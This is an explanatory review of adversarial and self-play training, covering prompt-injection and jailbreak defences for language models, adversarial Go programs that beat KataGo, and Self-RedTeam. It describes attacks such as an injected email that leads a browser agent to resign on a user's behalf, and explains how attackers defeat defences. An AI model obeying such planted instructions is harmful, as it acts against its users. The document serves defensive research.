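# Do models hardened by self-play hold up against attackers they were not trained with?

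## Training against an attacker, and how the result is tested

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model resist hostile inputs by showing it such inputs during training and rewarding it for handling them properly. Researchers developed it on image classifiers and now apply it to large language models, mostly to stop outsiders from steering those models through text. In some versions, a second model writes the hostile inputs and the two learn together. The attacker earns reward when an attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward when it resists one. This is called co-training or self-play, after the game programs that learned by playing against themselves. A defender trained this way resists the attacker it trained with fairly well, largely because it was rewarded for doing so. How well it resists other attackers depends a good deal on who they are and how many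 tries they get.

### Injections, jailbreaks and the ranking of instructions

A language model reads the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request, and whatever its tools fetch from outside as one run of text. An agent is a model that also acts on what it reads, for instance by sending email or clicking through web pages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent built into the company's Atlas browser. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the attacker's email, treats it as authoritative, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

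This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to direct it. It is indirect because the text is in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. In a direct injection, the user types the text, as when an employee persuades the same agent to break their employer's rule against writing to anyone outside the firm. In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, for example by disguising a request for a phishing email as something harmless.

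The difference between a jailbreak and an indirect injection matters for training. A model can defend itself against a jailbreak by refusing. Under indirect injection, the user is innocent and wants the job done. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that halts therefore blocks the attack but still fails the user. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and go on using the rest of the email.

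Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, traced these attacks to a common cause: models often give a developer's system message no more weight than text from a stranger. Their remedy ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, in which case the model should ignore it, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to conflicts as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, yet robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, an early sign that such training can carry over to attacks it did not include. However, the training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

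OpenAI still uses this approach. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. But the model has only learned this ranking from examples, and nothing in its architecture enforces it, so an attacker can search for wording that gets the model to follow the lower-level instruction. OpenAI says in the Atlas post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

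### The objective, and what training puts in its place

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights, and $L$ a loss that is high when the classifier is wrong. The attacker picks a change $\delta$ to the image from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, typically ones too small for a person to notice. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If training brings the whole expression close to zero, no allowed attack works, but this guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$.

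For language models the same idea reads

$$\min_{D}\; \max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[s(A, D, t)\right]$$

where $D$ ranges over defenders, $A$ over attackers and $t$ over tasks, and $s$ is 1 when the attacker reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The expectation is then an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tasks on which the attack works. Taken literally, the formula has a silly solution, a defender that refuses everything. Developers therefore add the user's task to the reward: He and colleagues, for example, credit the defender only when it finishes the user's job and leaves the planted one undone.

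Nobody can compute the inner maximum over all attackers. Training replaces it with one particular attacker, call it $\hat{A}$, which has whatever skill and number of tries its designers could afford. Since $\hat{A}$ is itself one of the attackers over which the maximum runs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[s(\hat{A}, D, t)\right] \;\le\; \max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[s(A, D, t)\right]$$

Training lowers the left side of the inequality. Users of the finished model care about the right side, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will fall too. How far it falls depends on how close $\hat{A}$ is to the best possible attacker.

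Mądry's team attacked image models with projected gradient descent, which changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the runs on each image ended at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

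*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable, because wording changes in discrete jumps with unpredictable effects. These attacks also need a lot of computation. GCG, a well-known method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Search methods that rewrite an attack in plain language need only hundreds of trial runs per task, which He and colleagues consider practical for a test but not for producing thousands of training examples. The training attacker will therefore often be weaker than the attackers a serious tester can use, because it has to run at scale with limited computation.

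### Fixed attacks, attackers trained beforehand, and co-training

The simplest way to approximate the inner maximum is to train on a fixed set of attacks. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection, train on templated or hand-designed injections. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the attacks don't change as the model improves, and once it resists all of them it can learn nothing more from them. Nasr and colleagues think this repeats what happened with image classifiers, where training on precomputed or weak attacks soon failed against attackers who adapted. In their reading, only training that optimised attacks inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it optimised.

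Developers can also train an attacker beforehand and then train the defender on the attacks it produces. Wallace and colleagues generated part of their data this way in 2024. They used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a red-teamer, a model that looks for failures, to plant instructions in search results that would confuse the base model. In the PIPETTE experiments, the attacker also practises on the undefended model, and the developers train the defender on every injection that works. Such an attacker may be very good, but it has learned to attack only the old model and never probes the weaknesses that remain in the hardened one. Repeating the process in rounds helps with this. OpenAI describes doing so for Atlas, where it keeps training updated agents against its best automated attacker and gives priority to the attacks that currently succeed.

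Co-training in the strict sense updates the attacker and the defender together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes one such loop at OpenAI. At each iteration, the system samples a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. After a check that the attack is legitimate, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place, and reinforcement learning updates both models based on the result. Once the defender has learned to resist an attack, that attack no longer earns the attacker a reward, so the attacker has to look for another.

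Co-training is attractive because of the pressure it creates, but it does not always work as intended. With a single defender in the loop, early versions of GPT-Red often fell into mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to a few tricks and repeats them in different words. An equilibrium between attacker and defender would carry a guarantee, but training may never reach one, and the two can also keep returning to earlier strategies. The term "self-play" also needs care here, because GPT-5.6, the production model that OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red, trained on attacks from an attacker that had learned against a population of other defenders.

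### A ladder of tests

A held-out attacker is a human or automated attacker that played no part in the defender's training. Such attackers range from an old list of prompts to a team of experts, so it helps to sort the tests from weakest to strongest.

1. The training attacker on new tasks. The defender faces the attacker it knows, or unused attacks from it, in scenarios absent from training.
2. Replayed attacks from elsewhere. Testers take attacks that somebody wrote earlier, usually against other models, and run them unchanged. These are static attacks.
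3. An outside attacker that revises its attempts. It sees what the defender did, rewrites the attack and tries again, up to some budget.
4. An attacker newly optimised against the finished defender. Testers train a fresh attacker on this very model, or develop attacks for it at length, and carry what works from one task to the next.
5. Informed humans with incentives. People who know how the defence works, and who have money or reputation to gain, attack it in any way the rules allow.

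Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which was then among the models best at resisting injection. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest attack supplied with the test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the suite's simulated office tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in the suite's three other environments, so they were not specific to the tasks used to develop them.

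A pass on one rung does not carry over to the next, partly because of the inequality above. A stronger test admits more attackers or more effort, and the maximum over a larger set can only be the same or higher. The gaps between rungs also have specific causes. An attacker with only three tricks will try only those three, however many new tasks it is given, so the first rung measures transfer across tasks but hardly measures transfer across attackers.

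Replayed attacks have a different weakness, which is that they were selected because they worked against some earlier model. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had succeeded against robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A hardened model may therefore resist a public list of attacks largely because those attacks were developed against less robust models.

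When attackers can revise their attacks, the result depends heavily on how many attempts and how much computing power they have. In the tests by He and colleagues, outside attackers get about 250 attempts per task, and an open model of four billion parameters, small by current standards, writes the attacks. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, arguing that a defense should not count as protection if a few days of GPU time can break it. A defender could pass the first test comfortably and still fail the second.

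Automated search can miss attacks that people find. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr's automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure combines the results of a competition with more than 500 entrants, so some of the lead may come from the number of people rather than their ingenuity. But in one set of injection scenarios, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had. Its developers add that people may still think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

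A working attack from any rung shows that the defender is breakable, but a pass shows only that these attackers, with this budget, did not find a way in. Nasr's team made roughly the same point, that at best an empirical test fails to prove that a defence is broken.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on both attack and defence claim to use "adaptive" attacks, but the term does not always mean the same thing. He et al. trace the confusion to two research communities. In machine learning, it usually means that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, which they call "defense-adaptive". In computer security, it means that the attacker keeps interacting with the target and refines the attack from its responses, which they call "iterative-adaptive".

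An attack can be defense-adaptive without being iterative-adaptive, and vice versa. If someone reads a filter's description and writes a single message to get past it, the attack is defense-adaptive but not iterative-adaptive. An off-the-shelf search program that queries the model 250 times is iterative-adaptive but may use no information about the defence. Much of the criticism in *The Attacker Moves Second* is about this second case, where researchers run a generic optimiser on a small budget and take its failure as evidence of robustness.

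One of Nasr's experiments separates the effect of iterative search from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time on a substitute request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An iterative search with no explicit knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time. The same search with full knowledge of how MELON works succeeded 95% of the time, after it found attacks that behave differently in the two runs. Iteration therefore accounted for most of the attack's success, and knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points.

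### One attempt and a hundred

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred. A model that rarely fails on a single attempt can therefore be almost certain to fail against a patient attacker. An ASR is nearly meaningless without knowing whether it is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and how many attempts were allowed.

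Real attempts are not independent, however, and published figures for Anthropic's Claude models show how far they depart from independence. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

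| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% in 25 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
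| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they are not a ranking of the models. (In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.) In each row, the measured figure is lower than the one the formula gives, and much lower over long runs.

The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives every harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The same average single-attempt success rate of 1% can lead to very different results over many attempts. If every scenario has a 1% chance of being broken on each attempt, a hundred attempts break 63% of them. If half the scenarios have a 2% chance and the other half are immune,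 a hundred attempts break 43%. If one scenario in a hundred always breaks and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1% no matter how many attempts are made. The single-attempt rate is the same in all three cases, which is a good reason to measure many attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

Repeated tries can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an experiment in which each scenario got a hundred tries, but every try used the same text against a model set to answer with as little randomness as possible, so the hundred tries were in effect one.

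An attacker that learns from its earlier attempts, however, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because its later attempts are better than its first. In an experiment with the GPT-Red harness, Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with attempts that built on one another, at the same number of queries to the defender. The attacker that built on its earlier attempts broke more scenarios, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

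An attack's measured success rate depends on how attempts are counted and how answers are judged. Most studies count a scenario as broken if at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs to get in only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a success only if all $N$ attempts work, which measures how reliable an attack is, so the rate falls as $N$ grows. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. When one success is enough, judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes one harmless answer in a hundred for a success, independently each time, then after a hundred attempts it will have recorded a break in 63% of the scenarios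 where the attack never worked.

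## Go programs trained by self-play and the opponents that beat them

The board game Go is one of the clearest tests of self-play because its rules determine who has won, so no judge can mistake a failed attack for a success. Between 2022 and 2024, two overlapping teams of researchers trained opponents that play Go poorly by human standards but beat programs far stronger than any human. The second team also trained one program against such opponents for nine rounds, and new opponents still beat it.

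### How KataGo learns

Both teams attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. KataGo learns only from games against itself (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). A neural network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses both to guide a search through possible continuations before it moves. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training shifts the move probabilities toward the move the search chose. It also shifts the estimate of the winner toward the game's actual result. The improved network then plays the next games. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

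There were good reasons to expect self-play to leave few weaknesses. In Go one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program playing itself always faces an opponent that profits from its mistakes, and training should expose and remove any easy exploit. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues had beaten simulated humanoids trained by self-play, but unlike KataGo, those players were below human level, so they may have lost simply because they lacked skill.

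Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed player than it would against an equilibrium player. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ positions. However, any opponent that wins regularly gives a lower bound on exploitability, so a team can search for one.

### An opponent trained on a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze one version of KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. They could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. A self-play program plans ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions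 of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules used. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still change the outcome. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, but when the team repeated the same training against that version, it produced a different attack.

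This attack exploits what the researchers call the cyclic weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround. Once KataGo's stones form a closed ring around that group, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human in KataGo's position would capture the small group inside first. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

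With 4,096 visits per move, well beyond human strength, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games to this adversary. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. More search therefore helps, but few users would wait that long. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 processor. The team estimated this at about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and later work lowered the estimate to 10%. Amateurs beat the adversary, so it cannot have beaten KataGo by being the better player.

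Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then tried the attack without computer help. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that somebody else ran. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. A person can therefore learn the attack and use it against more than one network. Without retraining, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, programs that the best humans almost never beat.

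### Training on chosen positions

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the hardened networks, after which it won 47% of 400 games against a network using 4,096 visits.

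In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went on to attack KataGo's December 2023 network, which had undergone about a year of this training. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The team trained another attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found an unrelated one. This "gift attack" sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, though its win rate falls quickly as KataGo searches more.

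In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng's team then trained an older cyclic attacker against the May network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo up to that point. The retrained attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

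Tseng's next experiment removes most of one possible defense of the method, which is that KataGo spent very little of its training on hostile positions and that people had picked those positions from attacks they already knew.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network as the defender and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker, and trained them in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. When the defender's win rate levelled off, they froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it.

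In each round, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training with. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because their games stayed in its training data. This training made it slightly weaker in general, and the original network beat the final defender in 66% of ordinary games at 4,096 visits.

The team then tested the final defender against three attackers it had never trained with. One, the ninth attacker in the chain, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The other two came from outside the chain and had no access to the intermediate defenders. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

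The two outside attackers are the better test of whether the defence generalises, and their results are mixed. At 256 visits, one reached a 60% win rate after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. The defence clearly made attacks harder at high search. But the ninth attacker's results show that winning strategies existed even there, so the outside attackers' failure at high search shows only that their training hadn't found one. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly improving, and Tseng's team could not rule out a similar jump by the outside attackers with more training.

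A weak attacker can make a defender look robust. The defenders from rounds five, six and eight of the chain seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly once the defenders used some search. The ninth attacker, which was trained for longer, also beat all three of those defenders. Tseng's team concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on mediocre strategies, and that the defenders had been no stronger than the last defender. Anyone who stopped after round eight would have overestimated the defenders.

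The nine rounds gave some protection against attacks the defenders had not trained against, as long as those attacks stayed fixed. The attacker that had won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 5% against the final defender, which had not trained against it. The researchers write on their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy". Over the nine rounds, training took 282 GPU-days for the defenders and 5,114 for the attackers.

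### A different network, and mostly the same attack

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might explain the weakness. Such networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and a method for judging whether a group is safe might work locally but fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program and found it the easiest of the programs to attack.

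Retraining for this attack took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer. The attack shows that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. The team still suspects self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

The table lists the results, with compute shown as a share of the compute used to train the defender. The attacker's share includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

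| Defender | Attacker | Compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, chosen positions | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| Same | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth in the chain | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
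| Nine rounds | Outsider, from an early checkpoint | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine rounds | Outsider, from the original cyclic attacker | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

Except for the gift attack, every attack in the table captures a ring. The rings differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but a human player who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all. The networks learned to handle each variation they faced and then failed on the next, which suggests that they never learned the general idea of a ring.

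The problem remains open in Go. Tseng's team did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. They cite concurrent work on a hybrid of the two architectures that handled a set of cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable. They also think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if somebody finds a way to produce varied attackers with less compute. Their experiment ran out of compute after nine rounds, so it gives little evidence about what fifty rounds would do.

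### What carries over to language models

KataGo's ordinary self-play only loosely resembles training language models against attackers, because its opponent is trying to win at Go and gets no special reward for finding positions that KataGo misjudges. The nine rounds are a much closer comparison, since the attacker's only job was to beat the current defender. That defender's record against its training attackers was almost no help in predicting how it would do at 512 visits against a new one. For language models too, a new optimiser targeting the finished defender can probably find attacks that the training partner never used.

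These numbers don't transfer to language models, because attacking a Go program is easier in some respects. A Go attacker knows after every game whether it won. The original cyclic adversary played about a million games against a series of progressively stronger KataGo versions, none of which learned from its attacks. Someone attacking a commercial language model gets noisier feedback and usually far fewer attempts, and the developer may update the model in the meantime.

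Go programs are easier to defend than language models in two respects. Their opponents can only place a stone or pass, whereas an attacker on a language model can write anything. Go also has no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attacks, while a language model can become safer by refusing harmless requests, which makes it less useful. Tseng's team argues from these differences that robustness should be harder to achieve outside Go. That seems right when the attacker has ample resources, but it's less clear when attackers get only a few tries.

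Even the good results in Go look less reassuring when an attacker can play many games. One outside attacker won 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. At that rate, it would have about a 98% chance of winning at least once in a hundred independent games.

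## Self-RedTeam: one language model trained as both attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam applies self-play to jailbreaks. One language model both writes attacks and answers them, and reinforcement learning updates the same weights for both roles. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models this way, with up to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They also proved that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely.

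### One round of the game

1. The system draws a seed, which is a plain request from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The others only resemble harmful requests, such as one for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model, instructed to play the attacker, reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. A harmful request should become harder to recognise but stay harmful, and a benign one should look suspicious but stay benign.
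3. The same model, now instructed to play the defender, sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before answering.
4. A judge model called WildGuard labels the exchange. It decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The labels determine the rewards for both roles, and reinforcement learning updates the shared weights.

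The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering benign ones, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. The attacker can win by provoking a refusal of a benign prompt, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus if its rewritten prompt keeps the seed prompt's harmful or benign label. Because the two roles train one network toward opposing goals, Self-RedTeam scales each role's rewards separately, which the team found critical for learning.

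The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds, and the defender gets the rest unchanged. A run takes two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 processors. Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The 14B Qwen model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in fine-tuning on the starting model's answers to benign prompts, which raised the win rate to 38%. Unless noted, the results below are for models trained with this mix.

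### The guarantee at equilibrium

The theorem concerns an idealised version of the game. Let $r(x,y)$ be the defender's payoff for answering prompt $x$ with response $y$. It is −1 if the response is unsafe, at least 0 if it is safe, and exactly 0 for a refusal. The attacker's payoff is $-r$. With attacker $A$ and defender $D$, the expected payoff to the defender is

$$V(A,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A,\;y\sim D(x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

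At a Nash equilibrium $(A^*,D^*)$, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. By the theorem, $D^*$ then answers every prompt safely, including prompts that $A^*$ never sends.

To prove this, suppose instead that $D^*$ answers some prompt $x_0$ unsafely. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would give the defender −1, the worst possible payoff. Since $A^*$ is the attacker's best choice against $D^*$, it must do at least as well, so $V(A^*,D^*)=-1$. But the defender could get 0 against $A^*$ by refusing everything, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

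This argument treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*, a successor to Self-RedTeam, that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. If a helpful answer to some prompt earns +1 and a dangerous one earns −1, a defender could give each half the time and still average 0. This problem arises only for prompts where some safe answer earns more than a refusal, because otherwise any unsafe answer would pull the average below zero.

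Wen and colleagues close the gap by using a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, so every answer it might give is safe. However, much of this result comes from assuming optimal responses to every prompt. In training, the defender gets feedback only on the prompts it receives, so it isn't directly trained to respond optimally to the others.

A defender that is safe at equilibrium also isn't necessarily useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that the defender can refuse everything at equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer beats a refusal, this defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker can't push the defender's payoff below zero. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful prompts and helps with everything else, would also earn zero against this attacker. In practice,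 Self-RedTeam relies on its benign seeds and its penalty for wrongful refusals to distinguish the two defenders. This worked fairly well. The Llama model's compliance with benign prompts that look like attacks fell only from 98% to 94%, but in a version whose safety training had been removed beforehand, it fell from 99% to 81%.

### Whether training meets the conditions

The proof applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it will, and their finished models are not at one. A defender at equilibrium would answer every prompt safely, but after training, the 14B Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 37% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. The team notes that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, but this was against its own training attacker. A mediocre attacker would produce the same curve,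 as the defenders in rounds five, six and eight of the Go experiment showed.

The proof also requires a global equilibrium. It compares the current players with very different ones, an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either role but a large change would.

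Another condition is that the attacker can produce any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker has only one message in which to rewrite a given request, and it is penalized for writing differently from its starting model. It is therefore unlikely to find the near-gibberish suffixes that gradient methods such as GCG produce, and it cannot build up to a harmful request over a conversation. Wen and colleagues tested the 7B Qwen model on such conversations, using 1,580 attack plans for 158 harmful requests. The plans succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model and 50.4% against the Self-RedTeam version.

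Liu and colleagues partly concede this point. In an appendix, they treat the extra reward terms as limits on which attackers and defenders the game allows, and claim safety only against the allowed attackers. They say the theorem holds unchanged in this restricted game. But the last step of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, and the restricted game excludes that defender because it refuses benign requests. Using a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers benign ones could repair the proof, if the game allows one.

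In the theorem, an answer is "safe" if the judge labels it safe. If WildGuard labels a dangerous answer harmless, training rewards the defender for giving it. To check for this, the team trained another model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. When scored by WildGuard, that model did better than the original Self-RedTeam model on 8 of 11 measures. The gains also appeared in tests with other judges, so they probably don't come only from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes.

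Estimates of how much Self-RedTeam helps vary widely. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, Liu and colleagues found that it cut the 7B model's rate of harmful answers from 86% to 49%. Wen and colleagues, using Qwen3Guard as the judge, measured a drop from 70% to 44%, and La Malfa and colleagues measured a drop from 90% to 73%. The relative reduction therefore ranges from 19% to 43%. Differences in judges, settings and prompt samples could all contribute to this variation.

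### What the defenders faced

The abstract reports safety improvements of up to 95%. This matches the Llama model's result on harmful requests that no attacker had disguised, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Across all nine measures of harmful behaviour, the average improvement for the four models that already had safety training was between 33% and 45%.

The table sorts the main tests by the ladder in the opening section. It shows attack success rates for the 7B Qwen model before and after training. Each rate is a share of prompts, except in the last three tests, where it is a share of harmful requests.

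| Kind of test | Benchmark or attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | WildGuardTest, plain requests | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| No attack | HarmBench, plain requests | 16.3% | 4.4% |
| Replayed attacks | WildJailbreak, adversarial | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Replayed attacks | WildGuardTest, adversarial | 30.3% | 17.9% |
| Replayed attacks | DAN, jailbreaks collected online | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| Replayed attacks | HarmBench, adversarial | 27.8% | 16.1% |
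| Outside attacker that revises | PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Outside attacker that revises | AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Outside attacker that revises | X-Teaming | 88% | 80% |

Three further benchmarks of harmful requests (OR-Bench-Toxic, StrongREJECT and part of XSTest) also use plain requests. HarmBench's adversarial set contains stored attacks that GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN produced against older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. These methods adapt to their target, but the stored attacks were not adapted to the defender. WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts were absent from training, but they are not entirely new to the defender because the training seeds came from the same dataset.

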